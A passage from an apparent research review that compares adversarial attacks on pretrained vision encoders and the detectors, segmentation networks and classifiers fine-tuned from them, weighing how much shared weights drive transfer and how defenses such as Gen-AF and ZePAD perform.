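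### AdvEncoder's generator and its frequency term

In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) assume the same kind of attacker, but one who also doesn't know the encoder's training data. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator that turns a fixed vector of random numbers into a perturbation. Because the generator's input is always the same, once trained it produces the same perturbation for every image.

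Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

L = L_adv + 5 · L_hfc + L_q

The first term concerns the encoder's output g:

L_adv = log [ exp(S(g(x + δ), g(x)) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(S(g(x + δ), g(xⱼ)) / τ) ]

S is cosine similarity, the xⱼ are other images and τ is a constant. Lowering L_adv makes the features of the perturbed image less similar to those of its original and more similar to those of other images. The last term, L_q, is the size of the perturbation. Including it keeps the perturbation small within a budget of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

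The middle term rewards changes in fine texture, on which neural networks rely heavily:

L_hfc = −‖H(x + δ) − H(x)‖₂

H is a filter that keeps only the high frequencies of an image. If H is linear, as such filters usually are, then H(x + δ) − H(x) equals H(δ), which depends on neither the image nor the encoder. This part of the training therefore favors the same kind of fine-grained noise whichever encoder the attacker uses. If that noise fools a detector, that is not evidence of shared weights.

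Zhou and colleagues attacked encoders from 14 training methods, all with the ResNet-18 architecture, at an image size of 64 × 64. In the main tests, the downstream users apparently trained only a linear layer on top, so the attacked model contained the encoder unchanged. The universal perturbation's average success rate ranged from 67% to 83% for encoders pretrained on ImageNet and from 61% to 88% for those pretrained on CIFAR10. A visible patch covering 3% of the image had higher success rates, usually above 90%. Zhou and colleagues report that the universal perturbation also remained effective when they fine-tuned the whole encoder.

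Zhou and colleagues compared AdvEncoder with L4A on six ImageNet encoders. The downstream task was STL10, and the attacker had only CIFAR10 images. On average, AdvEncoder succeeded on 56% of images and L4A with noise on 40%. L4A's rates are much higher in its own paper because that paper allowed a larger perturbation, used different encoders and computed the perturbation from ImageNet photographs. The two papers also count success differently. Zhou and colleagues evidently exclude images that the model misclassifies without an attack, since one attack in their comparison scored 6.8% on a model whose clean error rate was 37.5%.

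In their appendix, they also test the attack on detection and segmentation. They fine-tuned the official MoCo v2 ResNet-50 on COCO as part of a Mask R-CNN, then attacked both its boxes and its object outlines with a generator trained on ImageNet images. They present the results in a chart. In the text they state only that the attack succeeded on both tasks, and they mention no comparison with a perturbation made on a different encoder. The test is therefore a second example of a universal perturbation that still works after fine-tuning for detection, but it doesn't show that the inherited weights were the reason.

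### The same perturbation on another encoder

For classification, Zhou and colleagues made that comparison. They computed perturbations on six ImageNet encoders and tested each perturbation on traffic-sign classifiers built on each of the six, using the GTSRB dataset. The encoders have the same architecture and pretraining data, but their weights come from separate training runs. The table gives success rates in percent, with one column per source encoder. On the diagonal, source and victim are the same encoder.

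| Victim | SimCLR | MoCo v2 | BYOL | DINO | Barlow Twins | NNCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 64.3 | 63.6 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 73.2 | 70.7 |
| MoCo v2 | 57.8 | 70.9 | 62.5 | 58.2 | 73.4 | 68.6 |
| BYOL | 62.2 | 74.1 | 73.8 | 67.7 | 73.3 | 70.5 |
| DINO | 58.1 | 63.4 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 71.7 | 65.7 |
| Barlow Twins | 61.9 | 60.2 | 55.3 | 52.0 | 74.2 | 67.8 |
| NNCLR | 58.9 | 61.8 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 67.1 | 67.7 |

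The attack's average success rate is 69.8% when the victim is built on the encoder used to make the perturbation and 63.6% when it is built on a different one. Differences in source strength and victim fragility cancel in these averages, so sharing the encoder adds 6.2 points. About nine tenths of the success remains when the victim shares no weights with the source. Perturbations made on NNCLR fooled four of the five other victims slightly more often than the victim built on NNCLR.

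The six-point difference reflects training method as well as shared weights, because different encoders in this table also differ in training method. Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with source encoders trained on CIFAR10 instead of ImageNet, so that no source shared weights with any victim. Pairs with the same training method still scored 1.8 points higher than the others. If training method adds as much between ImageNet encoders, identical weights account for only about four of the six points.

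Different pretraining data reduced transfer more than different weights did. Perturbations made from CIFAR10 encoders succeeded on 51.7% of images on average, 12 points less than those made from ImageNet encoders did on encoders other than their source. The BYOL encoder trained on CIFAR10 was an unusually weak source, averaging 28.6%. Excluding BYOL sources from both sets of results reduces the gap to 8 points.

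These victim models probably contained the source encoder unchanged, so sharing weights should have a larger effect in this test than it would after full fine-tuning. The small effect still doesn't rule out a larger one with other attacks or models. AdvEncoder's frequency term may make its perturbations less specific to one encoder than those of other attacks, and the result comes from one small architecture and one downstream dataset.

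A targeted attack might depend more on the encoder's exact weights than an untargeted one. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a generator to perturb each image so that the encoder gives it the same features as a picture chosen by the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the downstream classifier then puts both pictures in the same class. When the encoders were pretrained and the generator was trained on CIFAR10, the attack succeeded on 93% of STL10 images on average but only 61% of images from ANIMALS10, a dataset of animal photographs. Two separately trained encoders can arrange their features differently, so a perturbation that matches the attacker's picture in one may not match it in the other. A targeted attack could therefore reveal a dependence on shared weights that an untargeted one would not.

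The same comparison could be made for detectors by fine-tuning a Mask R-CNN from each of the MoCo and SimCLRv2 ResNet-50 encoders that Ban and Dong already attacked. The result would still partly reflect the difference in training method.

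## Vision transformer attacks on a fine-tuned detector and segmentation model

For most of the detectors discussed so far, the backbone's starting weights have to be inferred. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked a detector and a segmentation network that both started from the same type of public encoder, using perturbations computed on that encoder. Their attack, DTA, makes a new perturbation for each image, unlike Ban and Dong's universal attack. It lowered the detector's mAP from 51.5 to 35.6 and the segmentation network's mIoU from 48.1 to 15.5. However, they didn't test a model with the same architecture but different starting weights, so the drops don't show how much the inherited weights contributed.

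### Lowering the similarity of tokens

A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, which is a list of numbers. ViT-base, the size Zheng and colleagues used most, has 12 layers, and each layer updates every token with information from the others. It represents a 224 × 224 image as 196 patch tokens and one token for the whole image, each with 768 numbers. The detection and segmentation tests used an MAE (masked autoencoder) encoder, which was trained to fill in hidden patches.

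DTA tries to make the tokens of the perturbed image x′ point in different directions from those of the original x. For layer k, it computes the average cosine similarity

Sₖ(x, x′) = (1/T) · Σₜ cos(fₖ(x)ₜ, fₖ(x′)ₜ)

where T is the number of tokens and fₖ(x)ₜ is token t after layer k. The cosine is 1 when two tokens point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Zheng and colleagues compare the tokens one at a time because joining them would give a single vector of 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers. In so many dimensions, they argue, the similarity between different images tends toward the same value.

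The attack has four steps:

1. Add random noise within the budget, ε = 10. (For the unchanged image, S is at its maximum of 1, so its gradient is zero and gives the attack no direction.)
2. Take three large PGD steps that lower S at the first layer. If S falls below 0.25, keep the result and stop.
3. Otherwise, start again from noise and lower S at many layers together, from a third of the way up to the last. In ViT-base, these are layers 4 to 12.
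4. Choose the four layers where S ended lowest, start from noise once more and attack only those, with 20 smaller steps.

In tests on CIFAR10, DTA had higher success rates against the fine-tuned classifiers when S was lower, whichever layer it attacked. The most vulnerable layers depended on how the encoder was trained: layers 1 to 3 for MAE, layers 7 to 9 for DINO, and the last two for AugReg, which was trained with labels. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this explains why older papers attacked middle layers and newer ones attack early layers, since older encoders were usually trained with labels and newer ones often aren't. Their result for DINO, which was also trained without labels, does not fit that explanation.

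### Results on the detector and the segmentation network

The detector, ViTDet, has a plain vision transformer as its backbone. It was fine-tuned on COCO, and the segmentation network, UPerNet, was fine-tuned on ADE20K. Both started from an MAE ViT-base. Zheng and colleagues compared DTA with Ban and Dong's universal attack L4A and with NRDM, which maximizes the distance between the feature maps of the clean and perturbed images. They ran NRDM on layer 8.

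| Attack | ViTDet, mAP | ViTDet, mAP at IoU 0.5 | UPerNet, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 72.1 | 48.13 |
| NRDM | 45.8 | 66.0 | 23.95 |
| L4A | 35.7 | 54.3 | 17.45 |
| DTA | 35.6 | 53.9 | 15.54 |

Under DTA, the detector kept 69% of its score and the segmentation network 32%. Part of this difference probably comes from how much of each image the attack covered. Detectors often pad images to a common size, and perturbing the padding would be pointless, so Zheng and colleagues perturbed only a 448 × 448 square in the upper left corner. For the segmentation network, UPerNet, the perturbed region was 512 × 512. A typical COCO photograph measures 640 × 480, so the detector's square would cover about two thirds of it, or only about a quarter if they cropped after ViTDet's usual enlargement to 1,024 pixels. Objects outside the square were untouched, so the test understates what the attack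 could do to a whole image.

The detector's features may also have moved further from the encoder's than the segmentation model's did. *ViT-Split* (2025) compares the features of another encoder, DINOv2, after pretraining, segmentation training and detection training. The early layers respond to similar low-level detail in all three. In the deeper layers, the pretrained and segmentation features mark whole objects, but the detection features mark corners and boundaries. This difference in the deeper layers is a weaker explanation for ViTDet, because an MAE encoder is most vulnerable in its first layers.

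DTA had almost no advantage over L4A on the detector, even though only DTA could adapt to each image. Both attacks probably exploit nearly the same weakness in an MAE encoder. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an MAE classifier on L4A images, it also resisted DTA, with 96% accuracy on CIFAR10. A DINO classifier trained the same way resisted L4A but had only 24% accuracy under DTA.

L4A also damaged segmentation far more in this test than in Ban and Dong's own, where the same kind of network kept at least 39.4 mIoU despite a larger perturbation budget. Zheng and colleagues tuned every attack and reported its best result, and they may also have fitted the perturbation to the image differently. The 22-point gap between the two tests of L4A is much larger than the 2-point gap between L4A and DTA.

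### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Most of the paper's experiments are on classifiers. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders in three ways on the ten datasets that Ban and Dong had used. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. LoRA and AdaptFormer freeze the pretrained weights. LoRA trains small matrices and adds their product to the weights of the attention layers, while AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules beside the fully connected layers. The table gives the average error rate under attack, in percent.

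| Encoder and attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg, DTA | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| MAE, DTA | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| DINO, DTA | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| AugReg, L4A | 34.4 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| MAE, L4A | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| DINO, L4A | 23.0 | 48.6 | 56.7 |

Averaged over the encoders, DTA caused errors on 93.1% of images after full fine-tuning and 95.2% after LoRA. Both groups misclassified about 14% of clean images, so clean-image errors don't explain the gap. The gap comes entirely from DINO, and nine tenths of DINO's increase comes from two datasets, CIFAR10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. DINO's error rate on SVHN was 37% after full fine-tuning and 78% after LoRA.

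The fine-tuning method probably matters more than some of these error rates suggest, because they are close to a ceiling. On CIFAR10 and STL10, DTA from the MAE encoder caused about 90% errors with every fine-tuning method. Each dataset has ten classes, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would do equally badly. L4A is further from the ceiling on AugReg and DINO, where LoRA raised the error rate by 11 and 26 points. Frozen weights therefore seem to help the attacker, but a strong enough attack works almost as well without them on these datasets.

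Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) found a far larger difference in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*. They fine-tuned DINOv2, MAE and MSN encoders on ImageNet, either fully or with LoRA, and tested them on ImageNette, a subset with ten easily recognized classes. (MSN trains a network to give a partly hidden picture the same features as the whole picture.) On images perturbed to attack the original encoders, the LoRA models had 10% to 16% accuracy, while the fully fine-tuned models had 85% to 92%.

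At least three differences could explain the conflict with DTA. Pulfer and colleagues used smaller perturbations, with a root-mean-square size of about 2.5 gray levels. They attacked the encoder's final features instead of searching for the most vulnerable layers, which for MAE are the earliest. They also fine-tuned on ImageNet's million or more photographs, which may have moved the weights further than the small datasets did. None of the fully fine-tuned models in their test was a detector or a segmentation network.

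Zheng and colleagues also report that larger encoders were harder to exploit. With fully fine-tuned AugReg encoders, DTA's average success rate across four datasets was 93% for the small model, 88% for the base model and 75% for the large model. The comparison is somewhat unreliable because the base model's L4A figures are identical to those listed for DINO elsewhere in the paper.

### An adversarially pretrained encoder

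In one test, Zheng and colleagues used XCiT, a vision transformer variant whose ImageNet pretraining had included perturbed images with ε = 8. On classifiers fine-tuned from this encoder, all the attacks had success rates well below 30% after full fine-tuning and 45% after LoRA. The rate was almost 10% higher on LoRA models than on fully fine-tuned ones, although the two had similar accuracy on clean images. Zheng and colleagues base their warning about LoRA mainly on this gap, which is much larger than the 2-point average gap for DTA on ordinary encoders.

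Adversarial pretraining probably accounts for most of the drop in success, but the test also changed the architecture and included no ordinary XCiT for comparison. Adding one would still leave the cause ambiguous, because the attacker computed the perturbations on the robust encoder. They may have failed because the victims inherited that encoder's robustness or because it was a poor source of perturbations. Testing the same victims with perturbations from an ordinary encoder would distinguish these explanations. The test also covered only classifiers, but detectors can inherit adversarially pretrained backbones too.

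### Later attacks on segmentation models

Attacks on segmentation are most destructive when the encoder stays frozen. Pulfer and colleagues trained a simple segmentation head on DINOv2 using PASCAL VOC. Their attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed features after subtracting the average feature vector of a set of training images. When it targeted the patch tokens, mIoU fell from 81.4 to 11.6 with ViT-small and from 80.8 to 7.5 with ViT-base. Using the segmentation head's weights as well added little or nothing, lowering the scores to 9.2 and 8.9.

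Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, got a similar result on ADE20K with ε = 8. Their attack targets the encoder's output and also pushes its attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token, away from those for the clean image. On DINOv2 with linear segmentation heads, mIoU fell from 42.0 to 0.8 for the small encoder and from 45.0 to 0.9 for ViT-base. Attacking only the output reduced mIoU to 2.6 and 4.4, respectively. The same attack roughly tripled the error of depth estimates, from 0.49 to 1.46 with the small encoder.

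Two other papers start from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user marks with a point or box. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked a version that others had adapted to CT scans with LoRA. They compared its outlines with the correct ones using the Dice score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas). At ε = 10, MI-FGSM on SAM's public encoder lowered the score from 81.9 to 40.8, and their own attack lowered it to 5.2.

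Their explanation of the gap concerns the gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient that guides the attack is a product of derivatives, one for each of the encoder's m modules:

∇L · ∇f₁ · ∇f₂ · … · ∇fₘ

Fine-tuning changes the gradient of each module fᵢ from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇hᵢ, where hᵢ is the change to the module. Small changes can add up over many modules and turn the attack away from the direction that would most damage the victim model's performance. Xia and colleagues therefore add random multiples of the feature changes in earlier modules to the loss, so that the perturbation depends less on one exact gradient. This step alone lowered the Dice score to 6.3.

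The correction matters much less when the victim model's images resemble SAM's training photographs. On COD10K, a set of photographs of camouflaged objects, MI-FGSM lowered a score for the shape of the outlines from 0.883 to 0.372, and the full attack lowered it only slightly more, to 0.360. This model's encoder had small added modules, as in AdaptFormer. A simple attack can therefore still work after light fine-tuning on images like those SAM was trained on, but it can be much weaker when the images are different.

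*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang et al., 2025) extended the tests to a fully fine-tuned SAM encoder, apparently the one in SAM-Road, which traces roads in satellite images. The attack, VeSCA, finds several groups of harmful perturbations and draws a random mixture from within a group. With ε = 10, it reduced the share of the road network that SAM-Road found from 67.9% to 20.0%, while MI-FGSM reduced it to 34.1%. On Grounded SAM, which finds and outlines objects named in a text prompt, VeSCA lowered mAP from 51.3 to 28.9.

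### Encoders with the same architecture and other weights

Neither SAM paper tests the same victims with perturbations from an unrelated encoder. Zheng and colleagues could have made this comparison with the models they already had. They used MAE, DINO and AugReg encoders, all ViT-base models pretrained on ImageNet, but attacked each victim only with perturbations made on its own encoder. Testing DINO perturbations on the MAE-based ViTDet would have shown whether using the detector's own encoder gave the attacker an advantage.

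They instead compared features, giving the same images to a pretrained encoder and its fine-tuned version and measuring how similar the two models' tokens were at layer 8. The tokens were more similar for perturbed images than for clean ones. The perturbation evidently disturbs both models in much the same way, which suggests that fine-tuning preserved the weakness. The comparison doesn't show whether a separately trained encoder would have a similar weakness.

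Pulfer and colleagues did test victim models whose weights differed from the source model's, using frozen encoders with classification heads. They computed the perturbations on iBOT, which combines DINO's training method with the prediction of hidden patches. The iBOT, MSN and MAE encoders are all ViT-base models with the same patch size, pretrained on ImageNet. DINOv2 has smaller patches and was pretrained on a larger dataset. The table gives accuracy on ImageNette in percent, for perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 6.4 gray levels. The SIA attack applies random transformations to the image while computing the perturbation.

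| Attack on iBOT | iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 85.8 | 71.5 | 90.5 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 75.1 | 49.5 | 85.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 5.1 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 80.0 |
| SIA | 0.5 | 17.9 | 13.5 | 39.2 |

With PGD, sharing weights with the source appears decisive, because iBOT failed on nearly every image while MSN lost only 11 points. With SIA, however, MSN and MAE lost about four fifths of their accuracy without sharing any weights with the source. How much a shared encoder appears to matter therefore depends heavily on the attack. The table has only one source, so it doesn't allow a difference-in-differences comparison. The encoders also differ in training method as well as weights.

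For segmentation, Pulfer and colleagues tested whether perturbations of the smaller size, about 2.5 gray levels, transferred between 18 encoders. Transfer was limited and followed no clear pattern, though it was more likely between encoders of different sizes that shared a training method. They did not try SIA on the segmentation heads.

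## How the amount of fine-tuning changes the transfer

Zheng and colleagues found that their attack still fooled nearly every classifier after full fine-tuning, but Pulfer and colleagues found that full fine-tuning stopped most of their attacks. One way to investigate this conflict is to vary the fine-tuning. The results in this section all come from classifiers, so applying them to detectors and segmentation networks is an inference.

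### Proxy models and the backbone attack

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, ran the largest such experiment, with about 20,000 comparisons. They started from 21 public encoders, most of them ResNet-50s and all pretrained without labels. From these they built 352 classifiers for four datasets: CIFAR10, CIFAR100, a set of pet photographs and a set of flower photographs. They added either one or three new layers to each encoder, then trained either the whole network or only the new layers.

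Each classifier served in turn as the victim, and the others from the same encoder served as proxies, which are models an attacker trains to stand in for the victim. An attacker who knows the victim's dataset but not which layers its owner trained might train a proxy on the same dataset but choose different layers. The attacker runs FGSM or PGD on the proxy and applies the perturbation to the victim. Arakelyan and colleagues compared the success rate with that of a white-box attack, which uses the victim's own weights, to measure how much the missing knowledge reduces the success rate.

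They also tested a "backbone attack", which needs only the public encoder B. It starts from random noise within the budget and takes PGD steps that increase

1 − cos(B(x), B(x + δ))

The attacks by Zheng and colleagues and by Pulfer and colleagues also lower the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features. For comparison, Arakelyan and colleagues ran Square, a black-box attack that uses no model weights. It tries random changes to the image and checks the victim model's output to find harmful ones.

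### What each piece of knowledge is worth

Arakelyan and colleagues show the success rates only in charts, though their text ranks them. Not knowing whether the victim's owner had trained the whole network or only the new layers lowered the attacker's success rate most. Not knowing the dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of new layers hardly mattered. Perturbations from proxies did almost as well as white-box ones when the owner had trained only the new layers, but much worse when the owner had trained everything. In that second case, knowing more about the victim barely helped.

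Knowing which layers the owner trained probably helps the attacker because it can let them build a proxy that shares the victim's weights. If the attacker and the owner both train only the new layers, the proxy and the victim have identical encoders, so the attacker has most of the victim's actual weights. In any other combination, at least one encoder has changed. The attack works much less well when the attacker guesses wrong, which is indirect evidence that the perturbations depend on the encoder's current weights and that full fine-tuning removes part of the attacker's advantage.

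Arakelyan and colleagues tested statistically how each training choice affects the victim's uncertainty, not the success rate. They measured the entropy of the victim's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many classes, and computed an F-statistic for each choice. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and a value around 1 or lower means that the choice makes no visible difference.

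| Choice in training | F, clean images | F, perturbed images |
|---|---|---|
| Victim: whole network or new layers only | 0.00 | 1,238.7 |
| Proxy: whole network or new layers only | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Victim: dataset | 2,812.3 | 1,184.1 |
| Proxy: dataset | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Victim: one or three new layers | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Proxy: one or three new layers | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The choice of which layers to train in the victim had no effect on the entropy on clean images but a very large effect on perturbed images. The choice of which layers to train in the proxy had almost no effect. This fits the idea that full fine-tuning changes how a victim responds to perturbations, regardless of how the attacker prepared, but these results do not show the direction of the change.

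### How strong is the backbone attack?

The backbone attack outperformed Square and nearly all the proxies, and Arakelyan and colleagues describe its performance as close to a white-box attack's, however the victim was trained. On average, it shifted the victim's predicted probabilities more than a white-box attack did. They conclude that publishing an encoder's weights exposes the models built on it, but the experiment supports a narrower claim.

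Square was a weak baseline because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed it ten queries per image, and they note that attacks of this kind typically need between 1,000 and 100,000. The comparison with proxies also changes both the weights and the objective, since the backbone attack disrupts features while the proxy attacks push the image toward a wrong label. Attacking features might work better even on the same weights.

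The success rates also count every perturbed image that the victim misclassifies, including those it would have misclassified anyway. For the five encoders that learned by coloring black-and-white photographs, the average rate was 88% to 90% on CIFAR10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR100. Random guessing would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time, so these classifiers may hardly have worked even on clean images. For the other 16 encoders, the average was 48% to 63% on CIFAR10 and 64% to 85% on CIFAR100. All these averages combine both ways of training, so they do not show how much protection full fine-tuning gave.

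In another experiment, Arakelyan and colleagues tried to separate the value of knowing the encoder's weights from the value of all other knowledge. They trained two sets of classifiers from one ResNet-50 encoder, with identical settings except for the batch size, and used one set as victims and the other as proxies. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as attacks from these closely matched proxies. They conclude that knowing the encoder's weights is worth as much as knowing everything except the weights.

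But the proxies came from the same encoder as the victims, so the attacker had the encoder's weights in both cases. The comparison shows that an attacker gains little by fine-tuning a copy of the encoder before attacking it. Measuring how much the encoder's weights help would require proxies built on a different encoder, and the study had none. For the same reason, the 20,000 comparisons can't be used to calculate the difference of differences that would measure a backbone effect.

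### A targeted attack before and after fine-tuning

Lei and colleagues' targeted attack gives an image the features of a picture the attacker chooses. They tested it on frozen encoders and on encoders fine-tuned together with the classifier. The table gives the attack's success rates on STL10, in percent. The column headings name the dataset used to train the attack's generator.

| Encoder | Frozen, CIFAR10 | Frozen, STL10 | Frozen, ANIMALS10 | Fine-tuned, CIFAR10 | Fine-tuned, STL10 | Fine-tuned, ANIMALS10 |
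|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.96 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| SimCLR | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.93 | 99.43 |
| NNCLR | 99.80 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 97.71 | 99.98 | 100.00 |
| ReSSL | 98.93 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 70.65 | 84.99 | 97.14 |
| SwAV | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.93 | 100.00 | 99.62 |
| VIbCReg | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

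Fine-tuning lowered the average from 99.9% to 97.2%, and ReSSL accounts for more than nine tenths of the decline. Most of the frozen results were at or near 100%, so the perturbations may have been stronger than necessary. If so, fine-tuning could have weakened them moderately without this showing in the results.

The choice of encoders makes the result look more general than it is. Lei and colleagues attacked ten frozen encoders but report fine-tuning results for only six of them. The missing four (BYOL, W-MSE, MoCo v2+ and MoCo v3) include the ones that best resisted the attack when frozen. The attack's average success rate against them on STL10 was 86%, and its rate against W-MSE was 69%. These rates had room to rise, so fine-tuning might have made a more visible difference for these encoders.

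### Did the encoder's weights stay put?

Lei and colleagues say the decline is small because a pretrained encoder is already close to convergence, so fine-tuning mostly changes the classifier on top. They did not measure how far the weights moved. They could have tested this explanation directly by comparing each layer before and after fine-tuning, as Ban and Dong did when they found that early layers move least.

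The argument from convergence is also weak. An encoder that has converged is near a minimum of its pretraining loss, where the gradient of that loss is close to zero. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of a different loss, which can be large at the same point. If θ₀ is the vector of starting weights, η the learning rate and gₜ the gradient at step t, then plain gradient descent over T steps can move the weights by at most

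‖θ_T − θ₀‖ ≤ η · Σₜ ‖gₜ‖

The distance therefore depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the new task's gradients. Convergence in pretraining limits none of these.

A high success rate also doesn't show that the weights stayed close to their starting values. In a separate test on CIFAR10, Lei and colleagues trained generators on four encoders and applied each generator to the others. All the encoders were ResNet-18s pretrained on CIFAR10, but they had different training methods and weights. The table shows the success rates in percent for the four encoders that served as both source and victim.

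| Source | SimCLR | SupCon | MoCo v2+ | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| SupCon | 84.8 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 88.1 |
| MoCo v2+ | 79.8 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 52.9 |
| SwAV | 93.3 | 84.0 | 53.5 | 100.0 |

Perturbations made on SimCLR succeeded at least 98% of the time on three encoders that shared none of its weights. A 98% success rate after fine-tuning is therefore possible even if the weights changed a lot. SwAV perturbations, however, worked only about half the time on MoCo v2+.

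On average, the attack succeeded on 100% of images when the source and victim were the same encoder and on 83.2% when they were different. Using the same encoder added 16.8 points, compared with about 6 for the untargeted AdvEncoder attack. The two tests used different datasets and pretraining data, but the larger gain supports the expectation that a targeted attack depends more on the exact encoder than an untargeted one does.

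A typical detector also trains for much longer than a small classifier. STL10 has 5,000 labeled training images, so 50 passes through them in batches of 256 take about 1,000 steps. Lei and colleagues don't give their schedule, but it would have to be unusually long to approach a detector's. A common COCO schedule makes 12 passes through about 118,000 images in batches of 16, which takes nearly 89,000 steps. If every step had the same size and direction, the detector's weights would move about 89 times as far as the classifier's. If the steps pointed in random directions, the distance would grow with the square root of their number, so the detector's weights would move about 9 times as far. Real schedules lower the learning rate during training, so neither factor is a prediction, but the difference in training length means we can't assume that an assurance based on STL10 holds for COCO.

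### Fine-tuning designed to stop the attack

Some of the researchers who developed the AdvEncoder attack later designed a defense against it, described in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024). They first tested several existing defenses on traffic-sign classifiers, using the AdvEncoder and L4A attacks. Two of these tests show how much a model can change before an attack stops working.

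One test pruned the encoder by setting its less important weights to zero. Pruning 60% of the weights lowered the attacks' success only slightly, although accuracy on clean images fell by nearly 30%. The other test used adversarial training to update only the classifier's last layer, and the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. Retraining the last layer does little if the features it receives are already corrupted.

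The defense, Gen-AF, changes the encoder in two stages. In the first, the defender trains the whole network on perturbed images, with a learning rate of 0.0001 for the encoder and 0.005 for the classifier. The small rate is meant to preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining. To the usual classification loss, Zhou and colleagues add 20 times the term

Σᵢⱼ [wᵢⱼ log(wᵢⱼ / w′ᵢⱼ) + (1 − wᵢⱼ) log((1 − wᵢⱼ) / (1 − w′ᵢⱼ))]

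Here wᵢⱼ is a scaled distance between the feature vectors of clean images i and j, and w′ᵢⱼ is the same distance for their perturbed versions. The term is zero when the perturbations leave all these distances unchanged, so minimizing it trains the encoder to preserve them under perturbation.

The second stage recovers accuracy on clean images. The defender nudges the weights of one layer at a time in the most harmful direction and records how much the loss on perturbed images rises. Layers with a small rise contribute little to robustness. The defender then uses clean images to train the 20% of layers with the smallest rises and freezes the rest.

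Gen-AF therefore combines a small learning rate with training aimed directly at the perturbations. If it works, transfer must depend on both how far and in what direction fine-tuning moves the weights.

### Accuracy before and after the defenses

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, whose three authors also worked on the targeted attack, takes a different approach. The 2026 defense, called ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders that the defender fine-tunes on perturbed images, with a loss much like Gen-AF's. The defender trains the third locally on clean images only. If mᵢ is the highest class probability that encoder i's classifier gives, its answer receives a weight proportional to

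cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5))

A classifier with 90% confidence gets about six times the weight of one with 50%. The idea is that the local encoder will be more confident on clean images and the other two encoders on perturbed ones.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over the same six datasets, all for ResNet-18 ImageNet encoders. The attack is AdvEncoder with ε = 10.

| Model | Clean images | Under AdvEncoder |
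|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Gen-AF paper | 71.8 | not averaged here |
| Gen-AF | 81.1 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary training, ZePAD paper | 64.2 | 24.1 |
| ZePAD | 88.9 | 74.9 |

Against L4A, classifiers with Gen-AF averaged 73.1%. Both defenses seem to stop most of the damage and also improve clean accuracy, which is unusual for adversarial training. On clean STL10 images with a SimCLR encoder, accuracy was 62.8% without a defense and 68.7% with Gen-AF. Ordinary PGD adversarial training reached only 22.2%, and TRADES, a version that balances clean and robust accuracy, reached 50.8%.

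Gen-AF raised clean accuracy from 62.81% to 68.69% for a SimCLR encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and from 81.99% to 82.14% for one pretrained on CIFAR10. The ZePAD paper reports a drop from 81.99% to 68.69%, but it compares the CIFAR10 encoder before the defense with the ImageNet encoder after it. Gen-AF did lower average clean accuracy from 93.1% to 85.5% for CIFAR10 encoders on CIFAR10 itself.

ZePAD's results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because much of its protection comes from the extra encoders. In one test on ANIMALS10, a victim model with a DINO encoder had 35.5% accuracy under attack. Adding the other two encoders raised this to 59.4% before any adversarial fine-tuning, and the complete defense reached 74.7%. So 24 of the 39 points gained came from adding encoders the attacker had not used, which suggests that the perturbations were partly specific to DINO. But DINO was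 the most fragile of the 11 encoders on this dataset, so adding almost any other would probably have helped.

### Attackers who know the defense

Gen-AF's threat model includes attackers who have the public encoder, attackers who also have its pretraining data, and attackers who have neither and must use another encoder. None has the defended classifier's weights or tailors the attack to the defense. The results therefore show that Gen-AF blocks perturbations made on the original encoder. This is the relevant test for transfer, but it does not establish that the model is robust in general.

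Standard adversarial training recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. In Zhou and colleagues' published algorithm, the defender computes them once, on the starting weights, and trains on that fixed set. The trained model may therefore not withstand an attacker who has the final weights, because the attacker could look for perturbations that were not used in training.

An attacker without those weights could still use the code Zhou and colleagues released to apply Gen-AF to a copy of the public encoder using other images, then compute perturbations on the resulting model. That model would be a proxy in Arakelyan and colleagues' sense, trained with the victim's method but not its data.

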